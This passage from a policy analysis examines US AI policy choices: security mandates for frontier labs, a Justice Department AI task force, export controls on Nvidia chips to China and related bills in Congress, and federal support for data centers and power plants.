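| Secure data centers | Write standards, or pay for sites and equipment | Help, unless labs have to use them |
| Binding security standards | Forbid certain work at labs below a set level | Mandate |

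The Trump administration has mostly chosen to help labs with security. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called for defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with developers against hackers and insider threats. It also proposed a center where companies and agencies would share information about AI security threats, and technical standards for high-security data centers that the military and intelligence agencies would use. None of this requires private labs to meet a particular level of security. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee likewise recommended sharing more threat information with companies and penalizing illicit copying.

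FAI's leading writers on AI have asked for less than Aschenbrenner has. The Biden order that Hammond praised in 2023 required developers to report how they protected their model weights but set no minimum standard. When Hammond announced FAI's renamed program in 2026, he highlighted other security problems, such as cyberattacks on utilities and government use of AI agents with "secret loyalties". Ball opposes security standards for now. Wiblin, who worries mainly about AI safety, wants Congress to require companies to fix their security before training more powerful models. His proposal is stricter than FAI's and resembles the first draft of SB 1047.

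The case for the government sharing intelligence with labs is strong, because only the government has that intelligence and a lab can ignore a warning it finds useless. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank possible measures. Information sharing came second for importance, behind a national policy for deterring theft and sabotage, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs, and they disclosed that several recommendations could expand its market. Labs can do some of the sharing without the state. By April 2026 they had begun to share information about distillation attempts with one another, as Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft* reported.

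A lab has more reason to hesitate over public money. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposed a national effort to reach the top security level. Federal funding could pay for precautions that a company cannot justify to its shareholders. It would also give officials a reason to attach conditions, and a lab that had built its data centers around federal support could not easily refuse them.

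### The Justice Department's task force

Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of October 13, 2026, and the Justice Department announced it on November 5. According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil AI cases, sorts out overlapping investigations and recommends priorities. It works with the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency body under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. It also advises on legislation and writes guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge a company's compliance measures.

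The task force can help punish a thief such as Ding, and the threat of prison may deter other employees. It can do much less about a hacker in China who will never enter an American courtroom, and none of the duties in the memo would directly make a lab harder to break into. But if the guidance on compliance explains which internal controls prosecutors expect, cautious companies will adopt them, and officials will have created something close to a security standard without a vote in Congress.

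If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it before they open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. Bracewell expects this to slow cases. The memo tells officials to avoid delays and lets prosecutors skip the notice in an emergency, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Delay is dangerous in espionage cases because a suspect may leave the country. Ding, for example, had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing by the time he resigned from Google.

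The new body has also absorbed the department's earlier AI task force, so the same officials now coordinate cases against people who steal from AI companies and lawsuits against states that regulate those companies.

### A lab under an SL5 mandate

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for a lab whose newest model can do most of the work of AI research. In a hypothetical case, Congress requires such a lab to meet SL5.

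Under the draft, the lab would sort employees into five tiers according to what they can access. It would conduct verified interviews with candidates for the top two tiers and with their references. People in the top tier would work under intensive monitoring and accept restrictions that continued after they left the company. If Congress insisted on real government clearances, the lab could generally use only American citizens for this work. Protecting training methods at the top level would be harder on employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and even living quarters on site.

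Inside the building, only top-tier staff could enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Two people would have to approve operations on the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, though others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

Research would then slow down. Researchers could no longer try out changes on the model directly, because the draft prohibits interactive coding wherever software can access the weights. They would have to write the code, submit it for testing and wait for a cryptographic signature before running it, then repeat the process even for a small change. The draft allows AI systems to write and run experiments in confined machines elsewhere on the isolated network, which would save some of the lost time. But a lab that trains one model across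 several sites might have to carry encrypted drives between them, and a researcher who knew one closely guarded method might not be allowed to work on another.

The lab would also lose revenue. Customers cannot reach a model on a network with no outside connection, and RAND thought that selling access to a model at SL5 would require more research. The lab might have to keep its best model for internal use or sell a weaker one.

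### Cost, foreign-born researchers, secrecy and open models

The case for such a mandate depends heavily on the size of the American lead. If it slowed American research by 10 percent, the figure in Aschenbrenner's example, while Chinese research continued at full speed, the United States would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out a 12-month lead, the mandate would have to reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. With a three-month lead, it would have to reduce the chance by more than 40 points. This calculation leaves out what terrorists could do with stolen weights, which would strengthen the case, and the possibility that SL5 would slow research by much more than 10 percent, which would weaken it. Small labs would also have the most trouble paying for the buildings and guards, so a mandate could protect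 the largest companies from competition.

Foreign-born researchers make up a large part of the workforce at American labs. Strict vetting could exclude them or drive them away, and some might then take what they know to a foreign competitor. Supporters of vetting reply that China can put pressure on employees with relatives there, and that Ding's case was real. But citizenship is a poor test of loyalty, since RAND's list of threats includes bribery and extortion, which also work on Americans. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from foreign agents, who are hard to catch. Rules that require two people for every sensitive operation are a better first choice, because they constrain a spy of any nationality and do not require the lab to identify one.

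Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice a lab's mistakes. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave it access. In a classified facility, an outside investigator would need a clearance and might not be free to publish. Congress could reduce the problem by protecting training methods while requiring labs to disclose accidents and safety test results, although some results would reveal how a model works. The law already allows much stricter secrecy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies nuclear weapons designs by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the government block publication of some patent applications. The paper discusses reviewing research before publication as a way to enforce an agreement limiting AI research. Officials who acquired such powers to win an AI race could later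 use them to enforce that kind of agreement.

Open-weight models limit what any security program can achieve. RAND observed that guarding copies of a model is pointless once its developer has published the weights. Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, so strict security makes sense only for models well ahead of what anyone can download. For those models, a binding standard would amount to a ban on publishing the weights. Conservatives who want to lock down the strongest models and keep others open would have to set a threshold, probably by estimating what a model can do or how much computation went into it. Ball objected to both methods when SB 1047 used them.

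## Export controls on AI chips

Better security at American labs cannot stop China from training its own models. Chinese labs need tens of thousands of specialized chips to do that, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones and have them made in Taiwan. Chips are also easier to police than files because smugglers have to move them physically. An export control requires a company to get a government license before it sends specified goods, software or technology to certain foreign places or persons. The United States has applied such controls to AI chips since October 2022.

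### How a chip comes under control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules. Its 2022 version looked partly at how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed below that limit, and BIS concluded that they could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It dropped the data-exchange test in October 2023, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Since then an export has gone through these steps:

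1. The exporter calculates the chip's "total processing performance" (TPP), which combines the number of operations per second with the size of the numbers involved.
2. It compares the result with the thresholds. A data-center chip needs a regular license if its TPP is at least 4,800. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needs one too if its performance density (TPP per square millimeter of advanced circuitry) is at least 5.92. This catches small, modern chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Gaming chips and weaker data-center chips face lighter rules or none.
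3. It checks where the buyer is and where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. In CSET's example, officials would probably refuse a license to send Nvidia's H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, but would probably let a French cloud company's Saudi subsidiary have the same chip.
4. If the sale needs a license, BIS and other agencies review the application. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse in most cases, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its merits.

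An exporter breaks the law if it ships without a required license. Deliberately ignoring warning signs is no defense, because the rules treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. Prosecutors can charge violators. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List. Suppliers then need a license to sell that company American goods or technology, and can expect a refusal. Congress exempted BIS from the usual duty to invite public comment before a rule takes effect, so officials can change the rules quickly.

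### The H20 and the H200

The formula, which the Federal Register (2023) printed with the October 2023 rule, is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed listed on the chip's data sheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip has a TPP of 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

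Nvidia's H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to the Japanese company Timewell, and its H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware.

- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368, about half the 4,800 threshold.
- H200: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, or 3.3 times the threshold and 6.7 times the H20.

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, put the H200 at "almost 10x" the export limit. That figure holds only for the 1,600 threshold for dense chips.

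Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the rules, and its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, where lighter licensing begins for many data-center chips. But the formula leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. Bandwidth usually limits inference, or running a finished model, more than calculation speed does. Timewell claims that the H20 beats the much faster H100 by more than 20 percent on some inference tasks. A chip with a low TPP can therefore be quite useful to a lab whose models reason at length before answering.

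The 4,800 and density thresholds still decide whether a chip needs a license. For China, a second set of limits now decides how officials treat the application. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, exports from the United States to China get case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at 4,800 gigabytes a second, passes both tests. Anything stronger faces a presumption of denial. The exporter also has to certify that:

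- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users;
- shipments to China will not exceed half the number of the same chip sold for use in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

### Washington's reversals

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups of countries (Mondaq, *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025). Eighteen allies could buy chips without limit, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusals. Every other country got a default allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), equal to about 50,000 H200s. The rule also restricted exports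 of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China, even though the chip passed the formula. The department used an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement on one named company for a named item. Four months later the administration let sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the chip.

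In November 2025 Trump decided against selling China a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. On December 8 he announced that China could buy the H200, subject to a 25 percent fee, JD Supra reported. To collect the fee, the government has the chips shipped from Taiwan to the United States for inspection and charges a duty there before they go on to China, according to Tom's Hardware. The chips may be routed this way because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

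The fee is hard to defend on national security grounds. A chip that would help China's military helps it just as much after Nvidia has paid 25 percent to the Treasury, and if the chip is harmless, there is no reason to restrict it. The decision was also odd because, as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out, the H200 contains a type of memory that American companies may not sell separately to China.

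Licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 showed that officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 11, Lau and colleagues reported. By comparison, xAI's Colossus, one of the largest American AI data centers, had about 200,000 chips of the H200's generation in mid-2025. Tencent was to get 150,000 of the approved chips and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. The volume cap did little to limit the number. The Effective Altruism Forum post cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow a million for China.

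None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling H200s to China. It still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### How much time denial could buy

The AGI argument for export controls starts with the claim that computing power limits progress in AI. Labs need chips to train a model and many more for the experiments that precede it. If models take over much of AI research, chips will also determine how many artificial researchers a country can run. The Institute for Progress made this last point, writing that a lead in inference could become "the key to maintaining a larger lead in frontier AI capabilities". By this reasoning, a country that denies its rival chips would gain time to make its models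 safe, prepare its defenses or stay ahead.

The institute estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. The range is wide because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less accurate, and it was unclear how far labs could use this. It estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would shrink the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Chinese labs could then build training supercomputers as powerful as the American ones for about 50 percent more money, and Beijing would probably pay part of the difference.

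A rough calculation converts these ratios into delays. The research group Epoch estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation language models needed for a given result about every eight months. If that rate continues, a country with 1/R of its rival's computing power needs 8 × log₂(R) months to match what the rival can do today. The delay is about 35 months when R is 21, 22 months when R is 6.7, and two months when R is 1.2. The calculation assumes that Chinese labs improve their methods at the same pace and that their supply of chips does not grow.

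The gap between actual models is much smaller. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put China only three to six months behind, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. By the same formula, a six-month lag gives the United States an advantage of 1.7 times. Sacks favored selling chips, so he had a reason to present the controls as ineffective, but even a gap twice as long would be far shorter than 35 months.

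Several things probably account for the difference. A lab needs enough chips for its own work, whatever the national total, and China can concentrate its supply in a few companies. Chinese labs still have chips they bought before the rules tightened, and they can copy some abilities from American models by distillation. Export controls probably do delay Chinese labs, but it is safer to assume a delay of months than of years.

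The most common objection to the controls is that Chinese labs can make up for weaker chips with greater efficiency. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, trained its R1 model to near-frontier performance on Nvidia's H800, which is weaker than the chips American labs were using. Built In credits a redesigned architecture and more efficient training. But the H800 was one of the chips Nvidia had designed to sell legally in China under the 2022 rules, so R1 is as much evidence of a badly drawn limit as of clever engineering. American labs can also adopt efficient methods once they are published and apply them to more chips.

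Gains in efficiency weaken the argument for denying China chips more when the concern is a fixed level of ability than when it is a relative lead. Suppose a model of a certain strength could shut down a power grid. As methods improve, Chinese labs will reach that strength with whatever chips they have, even if American labs are well beyond it by then. Chip controls can preserve an American lead for as long as the difference in computing power lasts, but they can only delay China from building a model that dangerous.

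### Chinese factories

China's best AI chip in late 2025 was Huawei's Ascend 910C. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* lists its total processing performance (TPP) as 12,032, about three-quarters of the H200's, and its memory bandwidth as two-thirds of the H200's. Huawei's older 910B has a TPP of 5,120, more than twice the H20's, so a ban on the H20 hurts China less than it sounds, at least for training.

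The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese factories would produce only 1 to 4 percent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2025, and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2025) identified high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis also forecast that SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, would nearly triple its output of Ascend processors during 2026, but the processors are of little use to an AI lab without the memory. Huawei did not plan to have a chip that matched Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027. Its software also malfunctions more often than Nvidia's, especially in large clusters.

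The institute published these forecasts in late 2025, while it was arguing for export controls. Even if Chinese output were three times the estimate, it would still be a small fraction of the American total. On this evidence, Chinese production is a weak objection to denying China chips for the next year or two, but a much stronger one for the 2030s.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can instead rent time on them in another country over the internet. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not say whether renting counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Because renting appeared to be legal, smuggling became partly unnecessary. In November 2026, Senator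 Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on chips rented abroad.

BIS announced a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips on November 16, 2026, and issued it three days later. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H200 chips at 15,832 TPP each, a very small cluster by frontier standards. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Existing providers above the limit have 90 days to get a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing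 Power* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licenses, with an exception for American companies that report what they send.

It is unclear whether the rule will survive in court. BIS had advised that a company providing computing power is not exporting anything, since no chip, software or technology reaches the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. BIS now says the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along. A data-center owner who relied on the old advice could reasonably object.

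The rule is also difficult to enforce. The exporter has to ask a foreign data center about its customers, and a Chinese lab can rent through a middleman, much as Chinese companies have allegedly used "transfer stations" to reach American models. But a data center that breaks the rule risks losing access to the replacement hardware it needs every few years, whereas smuggled chips can disappear for good.

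### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and major Nvidia customer, in 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China. Agents and Singaporean authorities inspected the company in June 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it that month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. BIS did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, about 17 months later. A listing requires an official finding of risk but no trial. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026).

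By then the case had become a political scandal. On October 29 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang acknowledged the affair, resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. The espionage claim remains unproven. Attorney General Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, Reuters could not verify the claim, and China rejects it.

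The scandal weakened the Commerce Department's resistance to tougher rules. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that his department, the State Department and the Pentagon had already agreed on stricter controls and that Commerce had held them up, according to dpa-AFX's *USA setzen Firma Megaspeed in Nvidia-Kontroverse auf schwarze Liste* (2026). BIS, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the remote-access rule. Little in the public record suggests that officials learned anything new in November about how many chips reach China. One suspected case cannot establish the size of the smuggling trade, and the Institute for Progress assumed in its export scenarios that China smuggles some Blackwells.

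### Deny chips or sell them

On the right, Hammond and FAI, which published *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, want to deny China chips, as do several Republicans in Congress, including Senators Jim Banks and Dave McCormick. Sacks and Nvidia want China to keep depending on American chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued similarly that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

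The case for selling AI chips to China is serious. Programmers write AI software for particular chips, and switching is expensive. If Chinese labs build everything on Nvidia's software, Huawei loses customers, revenue and the bug reports that would improve its products. Washington also keeps the ability to threaten to cut off supply. A ban would hand Huawei the whole Chinese market, and in time Huawei might sell to the rest of the world.

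But the argument assumes that American chips take sales from Huawei, which looks wrong for now. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so the Institute for Progress expects American sales to add to China's supply while Huawei still sells everything it can make. Beijing also protects its chipmakers with purchasing mandates and import bans, whatever Washington decides. Chinese regulators banned the H20 after the United States had agreed to sell it. PC Gamer cites press reports that they later approved imports of the H200, for which China had no substitute. These decisions fit a policy of using American chips without coming to depend on them.

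Washington has also weakened the influence it could gain from China's dependence on American chips. A supplier has the most influence over a customer who does not expect to be cut off. After the April 2025 letter on the H20, no Chinese company could count on a steady supply of American chips, and each later reversal gave Beijing another reason to fund Chinese alternatives.

Much of the disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. If it comes within three years, chips sold in 2026 may help train the models that matter most, and Huawei's market share in 2035 is a minor concern. If it takes 15 years, a ban will have given Chinese chipmakers plenty of time to catch up while sheltered from foreign competition, and keeping them small by selling to China could be worth more than a temporary lead. Hammond's 2023 forecast is consistent with either policy. The confident short forecasts he and others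 have made since then more clearly support denying China the chips.

Denying exports also does harm beyond the revenue that chip makers lose, because foreign customers learn that American officials can change the terms of a purchase after the customer has built a data center around it. Chip exporters already work under a strict form of the licensing that some people oppose for AI models. They need permission in advance and bear the burden of proof, and officials have wide discretion. The 2026 rule makes data centers in friendly countries answer for their customers, so the usual defense of the restriction, that it falls mainly on a foreign rival, is less true of that rule than of the 2023 one.

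### The bills in Congress

Many of these decisions rest on regulations that a president can reverse, so supporters of denying chip exports want Congress to write some of them into law. They are trying to do this through the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first claim on advanced chips before companies could sell them to China | Dropped from the 2025 defense bill |
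| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and limit remote access by Chinese AI companies | Cleared for the 2026 defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the 2026 defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Seek agreement with allies on chip-making tools, then apply American controls to foreign toolmakers | Cleared for the 2026 defense bill |

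Nvidia led the lobbying against the GAIN AI Act in 2025, with White House support. The January 2026 rule still comes close to what Banks, the bill's sponsor, had wanted, because it makes exporters certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. But BIS can stop requiring the certificate, so it is weaker than a statute.

On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the other three bills, according to Eastland. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, but both chambers still had to pass the final text and Trump had to sign it. Lau and colleagues described a November draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would have made the ban on the most advanced chips permanent, so the 18-month minimum Eastland reported may be a concession.

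The Chip Security Act would give investigators leads on smuggling, since tracking could show that a chip is in Shenzhen when its owner claims it is in Singapore. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Shortly before Huang testified to Scott's committee, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its own tracking software. But a tracker cannot identify a remote user. A Chinese lab can train models on a chip that is legally in Malaysia, so the remote-access provision in the AI OVERWATCH Act may matter more. That provision would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for its November rule.

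The MATCH Act targets the machines that ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan sell to Chinese chip factories. Those machines will determine how many chips Huawei can make several years from now, so the bill makes the most sense for someone who thinks AGI could take a decade, or who expects the contest with China to continue after it arrives. Negotiators softened the bill so that the companies could continue servicing restricted machines in China with American permission.

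Some conservatives opposed all of these additions. In the column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave chip limits out of the defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), to avoid harming the industry. The package would affect the H200 less than the debate suggests, because the sales ban covers Blackwell-level chips, which Trump had already refused to sell. The administration would remain free to license the H200, which is one generation older.

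## Federal help for power plants and data centers

American labs also need data centers to run the chips that stay in the country. Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers in 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*. KVNF's *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026) cites an Energy Department projection that data centers could use nearly 12 percent of the country's electricity by 2030.

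The federal government can help by removing rules, by providing land or money, or by directing companies and buying shares in them. Only the first is deregulation. The others give officials more decisions to make, such as which developer gets a site or whose order a factory fills first.

### What holds up a large data center

A large data center needs enough generating capacity, a grid connection, transformers, permits and a local government willing to host it, and lacking any one of these can keep it from ever opening.

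Hammond worries most about power generation. In an April 2025 interview, he said that China had added 446 gigawatts of capacity in a year while the United States had added none, according to TBPN Digest's *tariff chaos risks derailing the AI race America can't afford to lose* (2025). (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) The American figure must be net, since he explained that new wind and solar farms had replaced coal plants. China is clearly building much faster, but even as a net figure the American one looks too low, since Texas alone added 25 gigawatts from 2021 to 2023 (Chilson and Smith, *Comment on Request for Information*, 2025).

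Before a plant or a large customer can join the grid, the grid operator has to study whether the lines can carry the extra power and who should pay for upgrades. The typical power plant that opened in 2023 had filed its request almost five years earlier. Texas is quicker than most places because it connects plants first and tells them to cut output when the lines are overloaded. Chilson and Smith, of the free-market Abundance Institute, wanted federal regulators to set a one-year goal for the rest of the country, for new customers as well as new plants.

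Texas now has a long queue anyway. By August 2026 its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had requests for 474 gigawatts from more than 1,800 projects, about 90 percent of it for data centers. The state's record demand is 91 gigawatts (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Many of the projects in the queue will never be built. To discourage speculators, ERCOT required most large users to put up $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a one-gigawatt campus, before including them in its next study (Mondaq, 2026, *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections*).

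Transformers, which lower high voltage to a level that equipment can use, cause a separate delay. Manufacturers build the large ones to order, and buyers often wait two years or more.

Permits can take even longer. The full environmental reviews that federal agencies finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years and an average of 3.8. Chilson and Smith note that two out of three reviews exceed the two-year legal limit. But a project generally needs such a review only if it uses federal land or money or requires a federal permit. Many data centers on private land don't need one, so faster federal reviews cannot help them.

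The federal government has the least influence over local consent. More than 500 counties and municipalities restricted or banned data centers in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to The New Republic's *Trump Expands His Plan to Have Data Centers Take Over Public Lands* (2026). The magazine also cites Data Center Watch's count of at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that were interrupted in the first quarter.

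### Removing rules

Trump's July 2025 executive order on data-center permitting told agencies to remove an obstacle by speeding up environmental reviews, and to offer developers a public asset by looking for suitable federal land. A bill from Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, is more purely deregulatory. It would loosen federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power, according to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026). A libertarian can support the bill without any view on AGI, because it costs taxpayers nothing and leaves the risk with the company.

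Hammond favored a similar change for small nuclear reactors. Texas and Utah had sued, arguing that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no jurisdiction over these reactors. He suggested that the Justice Department could settle the case and let states issue the licenses. This would help only if licensing is the main obstacle. A speaker on a podcast from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy thought the commission does "a really good job" once it has a specific application to judge. If so, the reactors' cost is probably the bigger problem.

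Skipping a review can also backfire. Townsite, an affiliate of a Houston hedge fund, had a permit for a solar farm on federal land near Boulder City, Nevada, and asked to build a data center there instead. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages much of the federal land in the West, approved the change without a new environmental review. It considered the two projects essentially alike, according to KTNV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules*. The Interior Department's own appeals board found them "fundamentally dissimilar" and halted the approval in September, and in October BLM withdrew it for further study. Months after BLM's initial decision, Townsite still had no valid approval, and opponents of other projects had a ruling to cite.

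### Land, loans and reactors

The Bureau of Land Management has received proposals for at least 17 data-center campuses on public land in six western states. With related projects such as transmission lines, they cover more than 24,000 acres, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium*. The Energy Department has picked four of its own sites for private data centers, and the administration wants to convert old uranium enrichment plants. President Biden told the Defense and Energy departments in January 2025 to make sites available for gigawatt-scale AI data centers, according to High Country News' *This late-breaking Biden executive order could further empower the AI oligarchy* (2025), so offering land this way did not begin with Trump or with conservatives who expect AGI.

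Leasing public land at a market price is compatible with free-market principles, but a below-market lease is a subsidy. Townsite's last rent payment on public record was $1,207.67, in 2023, when the company was planning a solar farm. A site on city-owned land would have brought Boulder City an estimated $2.3 million a year in rent and taxes, according to The Spokesman-Review's *A legal shortcut greenlit a data center on public land*.

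The government also lends money. According to the nuclear-industry podcast The Atomic Show, the lending capacity of the Energy Department's loan office rose from $40 billion to $400 billion between March 2021 and January 2025, mostly because of Biden's Inflation Reduction Act. A loan costs taxpayers less than a grant if the borrower repays it, but officials still have to choose which projects are worth the risk.

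Hammond proposed spending much more public money. In the April 2025 interview he suggested that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum use $600 billion of tariff revenue to build 200 small modular reactors to one standard design. Small modular reactors generate up to about 300 megawatts each, and their parts are mostly made in a factory. Congress would have to approve the spending.

The sum works out at $3 billion per reactor. Whether that is enough depends on the reactor's size:

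- **Plant Vogtle, Georgia:** two conventional reactors, which opened in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion for about 2,200 megawatts. That is at least $13.6 million per megawatt, so $3 billion would buy at most 220 megawatts.
- **The canceled NuScale plant in Idaho:** a group of utilities gave up on six small reactors in 2023, after the estimated cost reached $9.3 billion for 462 megawatts. That is about $20 million per megawatt, so $3 billion would buy about 150.

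At these prices, Hammond's 200 reactors would supply 30 to 44 gigawatts, a third to a half of Texas's record demand. For each reactor to produce 300 megawatts, the cost would have to fall to $10 million per megawatt, half the NuScale estimate.

A standard design might lower the cost, since builders learn from repetition and Vogtle's reactors were the first of their type in America. The best argument for public funding is also about learning. The company that builds the first few reactors pays for the mistakes, and its competitors learn from them for free, so each company would rather wait. But committing to 200 reactors of one design would waste a lot of money if another design turned out to be better. Ordering ten first, and more only if the price fell, would provide much of the same benefit.

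Building reactors fits poorly with Hammond's own forecast. He said in the interview that within four years AI would be powerful enough to make the trade policy of 2025 look trivial, which points to 2029. The Vogtle reactors took about a decade to build, so a reactor program that began in 2025 would supply very little power before 2029, and Hammond was counting on natural gas to fill the gap. The reactors make more sense if AGI comes late, or as a way to make electricity cheaper regardless of AI.

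Any such subsidy should also pay for something that companies would not do on their own. Common Dreams' *Trump Pushes AI Data Centers on Public Land* (2026) reported an estimate by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy that five large technology companies received about $70 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Matthew Gardner, who wrote the analysis, called the breaks a windfall for "building what they would build anyway". Private spending is above $700 billion a year, so it is reasonable to suspect that companies would build data centers without federal help. That suspicion applies less to new reactor designs, which private investors have mostly avoided.

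### Priority orders and public shares

The Defense Production Act lets the government order suppliers to fill certain contracts first. A transformer meant for a hospital could then go to a data center, so a priority order speeds up one project by delaying another.

Public ownership is a more lasting form of intervention. In 2025 the Trump administration converted $11.1 billion of support under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, into a stake of nearly 10 percent in Intel. The stake came without board seats, according to Thubron (2026) in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. The government has since invested in nearly a dozen companies, many of them in critical minerals.

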